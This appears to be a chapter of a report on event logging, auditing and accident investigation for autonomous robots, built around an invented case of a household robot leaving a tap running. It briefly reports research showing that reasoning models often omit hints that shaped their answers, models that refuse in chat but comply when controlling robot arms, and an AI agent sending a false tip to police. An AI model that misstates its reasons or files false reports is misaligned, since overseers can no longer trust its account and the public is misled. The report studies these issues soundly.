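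Transparency for investigators requires an event data recorder, but IEEE 7001 describes the recorder's functions only in very general terms, according to *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the standard's draft version. The ethical black box supplies the missing detail. A maker could use IEEE 7001 to decide who needs to understand the robot, and the 2022 ethical black box draft as a starting point for deciding what to store.

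### A log of the tap case

The following log is invented, like the case. The numbers in brackets are the robot's confidence in each belief, from 0 to 1.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 23:40:00 | Robot | Replaced software 5.0 with 5.1 |
| Wednesday, 10:00:00 | Robot | Started "water plants" under Sunday's schedule; clock 0.2 seconds behind network time |
| 10:07:20 | Robot | Command: open kitchen tap. Measurement: handle at 80 degrees |
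| 10:08:05 | Robot | Lost grip on can |
| 10:08:07 | Robot | Beliefs: tap open (0.98); drain clear (0.93), based on image from 10:07:58 |
| 10:08:09 | Robot | Decision: "fill can" failed because can is not full; skip under retry rule 5.1; start next chore |
| 10:09:02 | Maker's server | Sent "Task 1 incomplete" to owner's phone |
| 12:30:15 | Owner's phone | Owner opened alert |

An investigator could use this log to tell whether the robot failed to sense the running water, failed to connect it with a blocked drain, or recognized the danger but still ranked the next chore higher. The entry for 10:08:07 shows that the robot had registered the open tap, but its belief about the drain was based on an image taken seven seconds before it lost its grip. A better camera would not have fixed this, because the robot needed to look again after dropping something.

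The log also links the decision to skip the step to the new software. It cannot show whether version 5.0 would have tried again, because nobody ran version 5.0 that morning. It has no water measurements either, so it cannot show when the sink overflowed or when the damage downstairs began.

Entries about beliefs are rarer than motor readings, but researchers are working on them. *Traceable World State* (2026) presents software that stores what a robot believes as a series of numbered snapshots, with a confidence level and a reference to the evidence. The software adds new snapshots without ever editing old ones, so a reader can replay the series to see what the robot believed at any moment. The prototype passed 38 conformance tests and caught the faults in its evaluation. This is early evidence that the record-keeping works, though software tests cannot show that it would keep up with a humanoid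 in a busy kitchen.

### Detecting an altered log

The owner, the maker and anyone else with access to the log may have reasons to change it. A *hash function* makes changes easier to detect. It turns any piece of data into a short code called a digest, and even a tiny change to the data almost always produces a different one. In a *hash chain*, the recorder calculates each digest from the new entry and the previous digest together:

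*L*ᵢ = H(*L*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *E*ᵢ)

Here *E*ᵢ is the new entry, *L*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous digest, H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the recorder joins the entry and the digest before hashing them.

A toy version of the chain is simple enough to check by hand. Each type of event has a code number, and the chain starts from 0. Each new digest comes from multiplying the previous digest by 31, adding the event's code and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. In this example, somebody changes "step failed", code 42, to "step completed", code 41.

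| Entry | Original code | Original digest | Code after the edit | Recalculated digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened tap | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Step failed | 42 | 92 | 41 | 91 |
| Sent alert | 77 | 19 | 77 | 85 |

If the editor changes only the entry, its stored digest of 92 no longer matches the recalculated 91. If the editor also replaces 92 with 91, the mismatch moves to the alert, where the stored digest is 19 and the correct one is now 85. The editor has to recalculate every later digest to hide the change. The toy function has only 97 possible digests, so the editor could easily find another entry with the same digest. A cryptographic function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

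An editor who controls the whole log can still rewrite the entire chain consistently. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security system for robots that language models control, therefore signs the latest digest at intervals or deposits it with a separate trusted service. If that service had received the digest 19 on Wednesday morning, a rewritten chain ending in 85 would reveal the forgery. The longer the interval, the more recent history someone could delete unnoticed. For high-risk settings, *AuthGuard-R* suggests a deposit after every privileged action, which in a home could include each use of a tap or hob.

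The checksum in the ethical black box draft would not have exposed the edit, because it is a non-cryptographic hash of each record by itself. Anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum. If a hash chain were added, the recorder would have to keep the last digest from the deleted part as a starting point for checking the rest, because it overwrites its oldest data.

Signatures from several parties can add further protection. *AUDITA* (2026) describes an earlier system, PeerReview, in which computers sign and log the messages they exchange, and witnesses audit the logs. The witnesses can trace a fault they detect to the computer responsible, and the records can disprove a false accusation against a computer that worked correctly. If the phone company's server signed a receipt for the alert at 10:09, the maker could not later backdate the alert to 10:08, and the owner could not deny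 that it had arrived.

None of this ensures that an entry is true. The robot in the invented log wrongly recorded that the drain was clear, and a hash chain would preserve that mistake. The chain also cannot be used to detect an event that the robot never logged, or a clock that was wrong from the start.

### Robots that run on learned models

A robot that follows a programmer's rule, such as turning left if there is an obstacle on its right, can log which rule it applied. A neural network turns sensor data into a command through millions of numerical parameters, and no single parameter explains the command. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) argues that investigators therefore cannot reconstruct why a robot acted as it did. Monitoring software can detect when a running robot violates a specification, but it does not record the decision that led to the violation.

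The framework in that paper, TRACE, builds the record into the decision process, so that each action can be traced through documented steps to particular sensor readings. Its three proposed measures of whether an independent investigator can follow these steps are evidence traceability, decision reconstructability and temporal continuity. This approach suits robots with separate stages for seeing, planning and moving. It would be much harder to apply to a single network that turns camera images into motor commands, because there are no documented steps in between.

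Even when a robot's software runs in separate stages, the log has to cover all of them. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner then made the car pull over when it should have stayed still. An investigator with only the planner's log would have seen the planner respond normally to the wrong information.

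Another approach is to run the same software again on the same inputs. *AUDITA* traces this idea to Accountable Virtual Machines, a system that records a program's execution and replays it on a reference copy. The copy has to behave identically each time, but language models may give different answers to the same input. A later system logged the random choices too. For a robot, the log would need the exact inputs, a digest identifying the model, and the seed (the number that sets the sequence of random choices). The maker would also have to keep a working copy of every version it had released.

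Accountable Virtual Machines cannot detect a problem when a computer faithfully runs flawed software. If the engineers wrote the new retry rule badly, the replay would still match Wednesday's log exactly and would not reveal the fault. An investigator would learn more by changing the software or the input, for instance by running version 5.0 on the same inputs or running version 5.1 on a new image of the blocked drain.

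### Whether the model's stated reasons belong in the log

A language model that plans chores can write out its reasoning before choosing an action. This text may not explain the action accurately, even though it looks like the explanation that the motor readings lack. In 2017, Charisi and colleagues argued that if a system was complex enough, any explanation simple enough for people to follow would be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie."

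Experiments on reasoning models support some of that suspicion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both are older models, and answering multiple-choice questions differs from doing household tasks, but the result shows that fluent reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer.

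The 2026 robot experiments in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* found a different mismatch, between what models refuse in writing and what they do when they control a robot. The experiments did not test whether the models' stated reasons were accurate. But they suggest that if investigators later ask a model in a chat what it would have done at the sink, they should not treat its answer as evidence of what happened.

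*Agent Flight Recorder* leaves out the model's reasoning and stores only the proposed action. Reasoning varies between providers and versions, may contain private information or trade secrets, and may be something customers are contractually forbidden to log. These are good reasons not to build a standard around it, but for a home robot, the few sentences around a failed step could be worth keeping for a short time, labeled as the model's output. If the output at 10:08 had included "sink draining normally", an investigator would know to check the camera image next, whether or not that sentence had influenced the decision.

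### Recording duties in EU law

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets two periods for keeping records. A five-year period covers data "generated in relation to an intervention" and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale or into use, and it runs from the upload. A one-year period covers data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, and it runs from collection. The one-year period applies to machines with wholly or partly self-evolving behaviour that can work at varying levels of autonomy.

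These duties might not cover the most important entry in the tap case. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk. A rule that closes the tap when the robot drops something would probably count, but a rule on whether to retry a failed chore might not, so the maker could argue that neither Tuesday's change nor Wednesday's decision had to be in these logs. "Intervention" may also not cover a remote operator taking control of the robot, because elsewhere the annex uses the word for tampering with hardware or software.

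Section 1.1.9 helps with the first problem. It requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make that information easily accessible at all times. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its installed software or configuration, whether or not the change is legitimate. An investigator could therefore expect to find a trace of Tuesday's update, even if the maker did not class it as safety software.

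Both retention duties exist "exclusively" to show that the machine meets the annex's requirements, after a reasoned request from a national authority. A maker could cite the word "exclusively" when refusing to show the log to the owner or the neighbour, since neither is a national authority, although a court might still order disclosure in a lawsuit. The restriction covers only records that the maker keeps because of these duties, so the maker can still offer owners a separate log for other purposes.

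Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changed when these rules apply and which products they cover directly.

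| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation's recording duties | Apply from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products still under its full regime | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the two new dates for the AI Act, which originally set 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where the technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly, so that makers do not have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery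 Regulation.

According to the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment requires those additions to reflect Article 19 and the part of the Act that contains Article 12. The logging duties for high-risk AI in machines should therefore return by August 2028, though their form depends on what the Commission writes. Until then, a cleaning company's robot may have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's narrower duties.

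A household humanoid could fall outside even those rules if it counts as a household appliance. It might then come under the AI Act as radio equipment, but only if its AI meets the Act's test for a high-risk system, and being able to flood a flat is not enough by itself to meet it.

### Fifteen gigabytes or a terabyte

A robot that works ten hours a week runs for 520 hours a year. The amount of data it records in that time depends mainly on whether it stores pictures.

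| What the robot stores | Rate | Data per year |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric readings | 8 kB per second | About 15 GB |
| One still every ten seconds | 307 kB each, as in the sample log for the ethical black box | About 58 GB |
| Continuous video | 4 Mbit per second | About 940 GB |

Five years of numeric readings would take up about 75 GB, and an ordinary one-terabyte drive could hold a year of video. Privacy is therefore a stronger reason than cost to delete recordings. Video from a home robot may show medicines, letters, children and visitors who never agreed to be filmed. Numeric data is less intrusive but still sensitive, because a burglar could tell from a year's record of scheduled runs when the flat is usually empty.

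AuthGuard-R recommends encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by role, and keeping only the evidence an investigation needs. The last is difficult because nobody knows in advance which recordings an investigation will need. A sensible compromise is to keep numeric readings for a year, delete routine video after two weeks, and protect a clip from deletion whenever a step fails. At two hours of work each weekday, two weeks of video take up 36 GB. A clip from two minutes before the failure to ten minutes after it takes up 360 MB.

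This would have worked for the tap, because the robot marked the step as failed and the owner found out the same day. It would work badly for a slow leak behind a cupboard that the robot never noticed and nobody discovered for a month, because the owner would have the motor readings but no images. Keeping all the video for a year would cover most such cases, but it would also preserve footage of everything else that happens in front of the robot.

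The recorder can delete video without breaking the hash chain if it keeps the video in a separate file and puts only the file's digest in the log. If somebody later produces a copy of the video, an investigator can compare its digest with the one in the log.

### Who holds the log

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) set out how the company handles data from Spot, a four-legged industrial inspection robot that often works unattended. Under clause 12, the customer agrees that Boston Dynamics may access and use the robot's performance and application data "in perpetuity" to handle support requests or improve its products. Its confidentiality duties still apply, and a separate addendum covers personal data. Clause 11.3 also lets the company keep "Robot Technical Data" from customers indefinitely, including images and the shapes of the spaces where the robot works.

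Clause 12 gives the company access without promising the customer a copy, and neither of its two purposes is to help someone with a claim against the company. A factory that buys several robots has lawyers and may be able to negotiate, but a household usually has to accept the standard terms. Spot's terms prohibit unstructured use in homes, so they were not written for households, but similar wording in a home robot's contract would give the maker permanent access to far more private material.

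Every possible holder of the log has a drawback. A log kept only on the robot could be lost in the flood or fire it is supposed to explain, and the owner could wipe it. A log on the maker's servers would survive, but in the tap case the maker would control the evidence about its own retry rule. An independent company would have less reason to alter the log, but it would be one more organisation with recordings from inside the home.

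The owner and the maker could each keep an encrypted copy of the log and deposit only the digests with an independent service. The service could not see what the robot recorded in the kitchen, because a digest does not contain the images or readings. If the two copies later differed, the deposited digest would show which one matched the original. If both disappeared, it would still prove that a log had existed on Wednesday morning, and the neighbour could ask the owner and the maker what happened to it.

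## Reviewing the record and investigating harm

A log helps only if somebody reads it. *Routine review* means reading records regularly, even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. An *investigation* starts from a known harm or near miss and works back to its causes.

In the tap case, the neighbour's wet ceiling made an investigation necessary. If the can had fallen on the floor instead of into the sink, the water would have drained away until the robot next used the sink and closed the tap, and the owner might never have known. The robot could have left the tap running on many mornings before a can blocked the drain, and only a routine review would have caught the fault before then.

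### Reading records at random

The simplest review is to read a few records chosen at random. Suppose a robot logs 1,000 decisions a week, two of them harmful, and a reviewer reads 20. The chance that both harmful decisions fall outside the sample is

(980/1000) × (979/999) ≈ 0.96

so the reviewer finds at least one of them only about 4% of the time.

| Decisions read, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one of the two |
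|---|---|
| 20 | 4% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 293 | 50% |
| 777 | 95% |

If the robot kept making two harmful decisions a week, a reviewer reading 20 records a week would take 25 weeks on average to find one. By then the robot would have made about 50 harmful decisions. The 25-week estimate assumes the reviewer recognises a harmful decision on reading it. The decisive entry in the tap log records a skipped chore, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't notice that the tap was open.

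Random checks are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 100 of 1,000 decisions were faulty, a random sample of 20 would include at least one faulty decision about 88% of the time.

A reviewer is more likely to find rare harm by choosing where to look. Suppose the robot made 40 of its 1,000 decisions while a tap or hob was on, and both harmful decisions were among them. Reading 20 of those 40 would find at least one about 76% of the time, and would take no more work than reading 20 chosen at random from the whole record. This depends on the reviewer guessing correctly where the harm will be, so it makes sense to keep a few random checks as well.

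### Waiting for an alarm

Software can also select the records. Yang and colleagues recommend that organisations log emergency stops, near misses, departures from a robot's operating conditions, and every time a safety filter intervenes. They also recommend deciding in advance who will sort these reports, preserve the evidence, notify others and follow up.

The tap incident might not have set off any of the four triggers. The robot made no emergency stop, and no safety filter intervened. Because the robot had classified the drain as clear, it would not have detected a near miss or a departure from its operating limits. An alarm for every failed step would have caught the problem, but a robot that fails at 5% of 1,000 steps a week would produce 50 alarms, nearly all of them trivial. An alarm for a failed step while something is still switched on would be much rarer and more useful, but someone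 would have to anticipate the need for it.

Alarms also depend on people reporting what they did. If a visitor turns off a running tap and tells no one, the near miss never enters the record. Yang and colleagues warn that unreported interventions bias the evidence about a whole deployment. They recommend protecting people who report problems and, where appropriate, keeping independent logs.

A harmful action may not look unusual enough to set off an alarm. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, working as a software agent with no robot body, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Detecting and reporting the tip took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported that October. Somebody had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage.

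### Relying on a summary

Most owners will read a summary on their phone, perhaps "4 of 5 chores done", and never the log itself. If the robot's software writes that summary from its own estimate of the state of the house, the summary will repeat any errors in that estimate. On Wednesday the software estimated that the drain was clear, so its summary would have mentioned dry plants but not a flood. The maker could reduce this problem by using the measured positions of taps and knobs to list everything the robot left open or switched on.

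People who write summaries can leave things out too. Yang and colleagues cite the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street as an example of an error spreading from one part of a robot's software to another. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, owned the robotaxi and had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024) together show what the company disclosed and when.

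| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 October | A human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. |
| 3 October, morning | On a video call with NHTSA, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. |
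| 3 October, later | Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video. It then filed its one-day report, which left out the dragging. |
| 11 October | Cruise filed its ten-day report, which also left out the dragging. |
| 3 November | Cruise filed an updated report that described the dragging for the first time. |

Cruise lost far more than it paid in fines. California suspended its licence to run driverless cars, its leaders left, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024). Newsday reported that the company recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update.

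In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also had to report every 90 days, for at least two years, on matters such as software updates and known traffic violations. By then, Cruise had checked its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. In November it admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors can go ahead with the charge if the company breaks the terms of that agreement.

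A hash chain would not have prevented any of this, because nobody altered the recording. NHTSA had the full video before it received the first misleading report, but somebody still had to compare the two. The neighbour's insurer should therefore ask the robot's maker for the log itself rather than rely on the maker's description of it.

### Bringing in an outside auditor

An independent auditor has less reason than the maker to leave things out, but *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that independence from the maker is not enough. It grades an audit on the auditor's impartiality, whether the auditor relies on the same underlying technology as the audited system, and the quality of the evidence. For example, an auditor who checked images of the sink with the robot's own vision model might misread them in the same way as the robot.

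Existing rules cover only some of this. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, covers the impartiality of bodies that certify AI management systems, but not the other two points. Article 12 of the AI Act requires logging but does not require the logs to reveal tampering. An honest auditor could therefore reach the wrong conclusion from an edited log.

Auditors may not need to see the robot's model parameters or training data. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* gives an example in which a robot detects a worker 1.5 metres away and stops. An outsider can compare the logged distance and decision with the robot's safety specification. This works only if the specification has a rule for the situation, so if it has no rule about taps, everything the robot did on Wednesday would pass.

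Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (FAccT conference, 2026) tried auditing robots deployed to clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals. The robots use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* turns the Act's duties on risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into specific audit criteria for each stage of the robot's life.

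When it began early in development, the audit helped with both compliance and improving the system. But Lucaj and colleagues found existing audit methods inadequate for robots. Those methods mostly suit software that learns from labelled examples, while much of the evidence for a robot like theirs comes from simulation, which does not guarantee safety in a real building. It was also hard to see how the trained software reached its decisions, and several organisations shared responsibility for the robots.

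One deployment is limited evidence, and a hospital has more to spend on audits than a household. An audit at home could also be out of date by the time the robot causes harm. An auditor who approved the plant-watering robot on Monday would have examined software 5.0, but the robot was running 5.1 when it flooded the flat on Wednesday.

### How accident investigators work

After harm has occurred, the person reading the log knows which period to examine, and the task changes from routine review to investigation. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for investigating accidents involving robots that work among people, based on practice in aviation, railways and healthcare. Investigators ask what happened, why, and what changes would prevent it from happening again.

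Safety-critical industries usually keep investigations meant for learning separate from those that assign blame or liability. In aviation, the authorities may use the information from a major accident investigation only to improve safety. An engineer who fears dismissal or a lawsuit has good reason to say little about the new retry rule. But the neighbour still needs to know who should pay, and a household accident will rarely justify two separate inquiries.

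Most investigations at airlines and hospitals are small. Each organisation carries out hundreds or thousands a year, many into near misses, and finishes them in days or weeks. A robot maker could investigate floods and broken crockery in the same way. However, such inquiries usually look at only one organisation, so the maker's team might overlook a problem in the building's plumbing or in the rules for selling home robots.

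In the procedure's four stages, investigators gather information, analyse the facts, draw conclusions and, if necessary, put remedies in place. For the analysis, Winfield and colleagues adopt *why-because analysis*, a method developed by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and others. The investigators list the relevant facts, including things that should have happened but did not ("unevents"). They then put the accident at the top of a diagram and work downwards, linking each event to its causes. To check a link, they ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

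Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with an invented accident. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. The robot should call for help but does not, and a neighbour finds her on the floor. The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the retirement complex. They also read the robot's ethical black box, which shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in Rose's home.

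They conclude that there were two accidents with different causes. Rose fell because she reached for a high cupboard, and the robot had nothing to do with it. The robot then failed to raise the alarm because it was too far away to hear Rose, repeated cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors, and it could not receive data from the sensors in her home without the hub. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have helped, because it sent its signal through the same hub.

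The robot had detected the lost connection and asked aloud for help several times. Like the owner of the plant-watering robot, Rose received warnings that she could not use, probably because she did not understand the problem. The investigators mainly recommend giving the robot a backup mobile connection and having it report such faults to a maintenance engineer.

### A staged accident

Winfield and colleagues invented both Rose's accident and its explanation, so the example illustrates the method but does not test it. They therefore planned to stage accidents with real robots and volunteers in their project, RoboTIPS. In 2020 they expected to stage three, involving a care robot, an educational toy and a self-driving vehicle. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one accident from the series, which volunteers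 acted out in Bristol in February 2024.

The robot was an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the arms to help with lifting. One volunteer played Paul, who wore it while putting boxes on warehouse shelves. Others played his co-worker and supervisor Mike, a second supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and a representative of the manufacturer. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole story beforehand, so the others discovered the accident or its aftermath as it unfolded.

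In the story, Paul and Mike scuffle, and Mike falls and goes home with a sore back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and starts lifting again before a new supervisor arrives. A box falls on his face, and the second supervisor finds him unconscious. The paramedic cannot move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff.

Two volunteer investigators arrived after the performance, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed the people involved and read the exoskeleton's ethical black box, which was designed to store a set of 12 readings every second. They soon realised that there had been two accidents.

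| Question | Testimony | Recorded data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said that he did, and Paul denied it | No arm movement by the exoskeleton during the scuffle, but no data from its muscle sensors | Possibly not, with low confidence |
| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Paul said the exoskeleton stopped responding; the manager thought that Paul was upset and might have made a wrong movement | Every reading dropped to zero | The exoskeleton lost power, with high confidence |

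The missing muscle data was an unplanned fault. Without it, the investigators could not tell whether Paul's muscles were active during the scuffle, so they could not choose between the two accounts. For the second accident, the log supported Paul's account over the manager's. The investigators were right, because the organisers had deliberately disconnected the power at a safe moment, when Paul was not moving a box.

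Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss. In a real accident, investigators would also have to consider a fault in the recorder, which had already failed to capture the muscle-sensor data that day. The paramedic's report that the arm was stiff would help, since a broken recorder would not cause that.

The investigators recommended setting a minimum distance between co-workers and anyone wearing the exoskeleton, and requiring workers to obey a manager who tells them to stop or wait for a supervisor. They also recommended a fail-safe to keep a power failure from freezing the exoskeleton under load, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

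Winfield and colleagues conclude that the recorder was critical to the investigation. That is plausible, since without it, it would have been Paul's word against the manager's. But no second team investigated without the recorder, so the exercise cannot show how much difference it made. They also acknowledge that nobody can repeat a staged accident exactly, and that a real inquiry would involve a larger team and take weeks or months.

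### Running the events again

Investigators of a robot accident can replay the recorded inputs, which investigators of human error cannot do. In a *counterfactual test*, investigators change one thing, such as the software version, and replay the inputs to see whether the outcome changes. The result can help answer the why-because question.

A recording is useful for such a test only until the robot does something different from what was recorded. Suppose investigators give Wednesday's inputs to software 5.0 and it retries the failed step. The robot would then turn its camera back to the sink, but the log has no image of that view because the real robot had moved on. To continue the test, the investigators would need a simulator or a real sink with a can lying across the drain.

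Investigators may also need to repeat the test many times, since a learned model can respond differently each time. If the old software, version 5.0, closed the tap in 18 out of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 68% to 99%. Investigators could say that it would probably have prevented the flood, but not that it certainly would have.

*AUDITA*, which Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen of Duke University published in August 2026, automates counterfactual tests for groups of machines and people who send one another commands. Each command carries its sender's signature, references to the earlier messages that prompted it, and the effect that the sender intended. After an accident, AUDITA follows these references backwards and discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. For those that remain, it looks for a minimal set of actions whose change would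 have prevented the harm, then reruns the events with that change to confirm the result. Each cause receives a grade:

ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

Here |*X*| is the number of actions that have to change, and |*W*| is the number of other events the test must hold fixed as they happened. If changing one command would have prevented the accident, and the test must hold nothing else fixed, ρ is 1. If two commands were each enough to cause the accident, both would have to change, so each gets ½. The grades do not have to add up to 1, because several people may each have been able to prevent the same accident.

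A high grade alone does not make a participant culpable. AUDITA also checks whether the participant broke a duty that the operators had registered beforehand, so it can report that someone broke a duty without affecting the outcome, or contributed to the harm without breaking one.

Du and Chen first tested AUDITA on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. They measured error as the distance between each method's grades and the correct ones. AUDITA's error was 0.159 without access to the problems' answers, compared with 0.589 for a language model used to read the log and name a culprit. The best rival method, which divides responsibility by a formula from game theory, had an error of 0.223.

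The researchers then built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated accidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents. AUDITA graded responsibility correctly in all the main types of accident. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned no blame, while the language models blamed someone every time, even though they could answer "NONE". In another 74, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because someone had failed to order a halt. AUDITA identified the missing order. The language models blamed an innocent participant in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the list of suspects included whoever had failed to give the order.

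AUDITA's perfect score on CulpaBench shows that it calculates properly, but not that experienced investigators would agree with it, because the benchmark's correct answers come from the same kind of counterfactual calculation that AUDITA performs. The language models it was compared with, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, are old by the standards of late 2026, and current models may be better judges. Du and Chen have not yet tested AUDITA on physical robots.

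AUDITA also loses its advantage when it cannot rerun events. On 184 fixed logs from another benchmark, a reduced version identified the right culprit 41% of the time, while the language models did so 41% to 51% of the time. It also cannot detect influences outside the recorded messages. A can slipping into a sink would not generate a message, so a household version would also need sensor readings of the can and the water.

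The verdicts depend heavily on the registered duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. In the tap case, AUDITA would treat the missing call as a breach only if there were a registered duty to call the remote operator whenever a step failed with water running. A replay cannot determine whether somebody ought to have had that duty, which is a moral and legal question.

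### Investigating the running tap

Someone investigating the flood would start with the robot's log, the maker's records, the owner's phone and the neighbour's account. The robot's log and the server and phone records establish the order of events. The robot lost its grip on the can 45 seconds after opening the tap, relied on an out-of-date image of the drain, and skipped the step under the new retry rule. The alert went out within a minute of the slip, and the owner opened it more than two hours later.

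Testing each possible cause in turn gives some less obvious results. The amounts below assume that the can sealed the drain completely, that the sink held 12 litres with no overflow outlet, and that the tap ran at six litres a minute.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The robot closes the tap within five seconds of the slip | No flood |
| The robot calls the remote operator at once, who closes the tap at 10:11 | About 6 litres on the floor |
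| The owner reads the alert at 10:09 | Probably the same flood, because "Task 1 incomplete" does not mention water |
| The robot still has version 5.0 | Unknown until somebody tests it |

The owner's two-hour delay in reading the alert may have made no difference, since an owner who read it at once would have learned only that a chore was unfinished. The alert's wording and the delay were each obstacles to a rescue, much as Rose's forgotten bracelet and the broken hub were. The investigator should ask what the owner would have done if they had read the alert at once, but treat the answer with caution because the owner now knows about the flood.

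The log shows that the robot lost its grip, but not whether the handle was wet, the grip was too weak or the can was too heavy. Motor readings and any surviving camera images might narrow down the cause. The log contains no call to the remote operator, so the investigator should check the operator service's own records before concluding that nobody called. To make up for the missing water measurements, the investigator could block the drain with the same can, fill the sink and time how long it takes to overflow.

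The neighbour's evidence is most useful for establishing when the damage happened. If the ceiling was already dripping at 10:15, even an operator who responded within a few minutes might have been too late to prevent all of the damage. If the first drip came at 10:50, there was plenty of time to intervene. The robot's log can't show when the dripping began, because the robot was in a different flat.

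From this evidence, the investigator could recommend that the robot look at the sink again after dropping anything, close the tap before skipping a step, and send alerts that name the hazard. Any recommendation to withdraw version 5.1 would have to wait for the comparison with 5.0. Yang and colleagues would consider the matter closed only after someone had recorded the finding, the decision and who made it, the action taken, and the result of checking that it worked. Here, the check would be to drop a can into the sink several times with the tap running and someone standing beside it.

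## Whether anyone is to blame

The investigator can show that the robot left the tap running under a new retry rule and that nobody called the remote operator, but this does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. Some philosophers think that robots will often create a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm that no person can fairly be blamed for. Others reply that such gaps are rare, harmless or illusory.

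### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of blame hold that a person is to blame only if they had enough control over what happened and either knew the relevant facts or were at fault for not knowing them. A driver who crashes during a first, unforeseeable seizure lacks control, while a cook who serves walnuts to a guest with a secret allergy doesn't know the relevant fact. If the guest had mentioned the allergy, forgetting it would be a poor excuse.

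Someone who is away has less of both. In the tap case, nobody had enough control and enough knowledge at the same time.

| Person and time | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, Sunday | Could change or cancel the schedule | Knew that sinks can overflow, but not how the robot would handle a failed step |
| Engineers, before Tuesday's update | Could change the retry rule | Knew that the robots use taps, but had never seen this sink |
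| Remote operator, Wednesday at 10:08 | Could probably close the tap with the robot's hand | Did not know it was open |
| Owner, Wednesday at 12:30 | Could no longer prevent the damage | Knew only that a chore was incomplete |

If blame required both conditions at the moment of the harm, everyone in the table would be excused, and so would someone who lights a candle, goes shopping and comes back to a burnt kitchen. Blame therefore has to cover earlier choices, and much of the debate about robots is over how far back it can fairly go.

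### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, and an operator who relies on it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves differently, responsibility passes to the maker. Someone who burns down their house with a candle has to answer for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer does. Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down for machines that learn:

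1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. Engineers train a neural network instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot read its contents to check what it will do.
3. A machine that works in changing surroundings has to go on learning there, and learning by trial and error involves making errors.
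4. In a growing number of cases nobody can supervise the machine, because it knows more than the supervisor, acts too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
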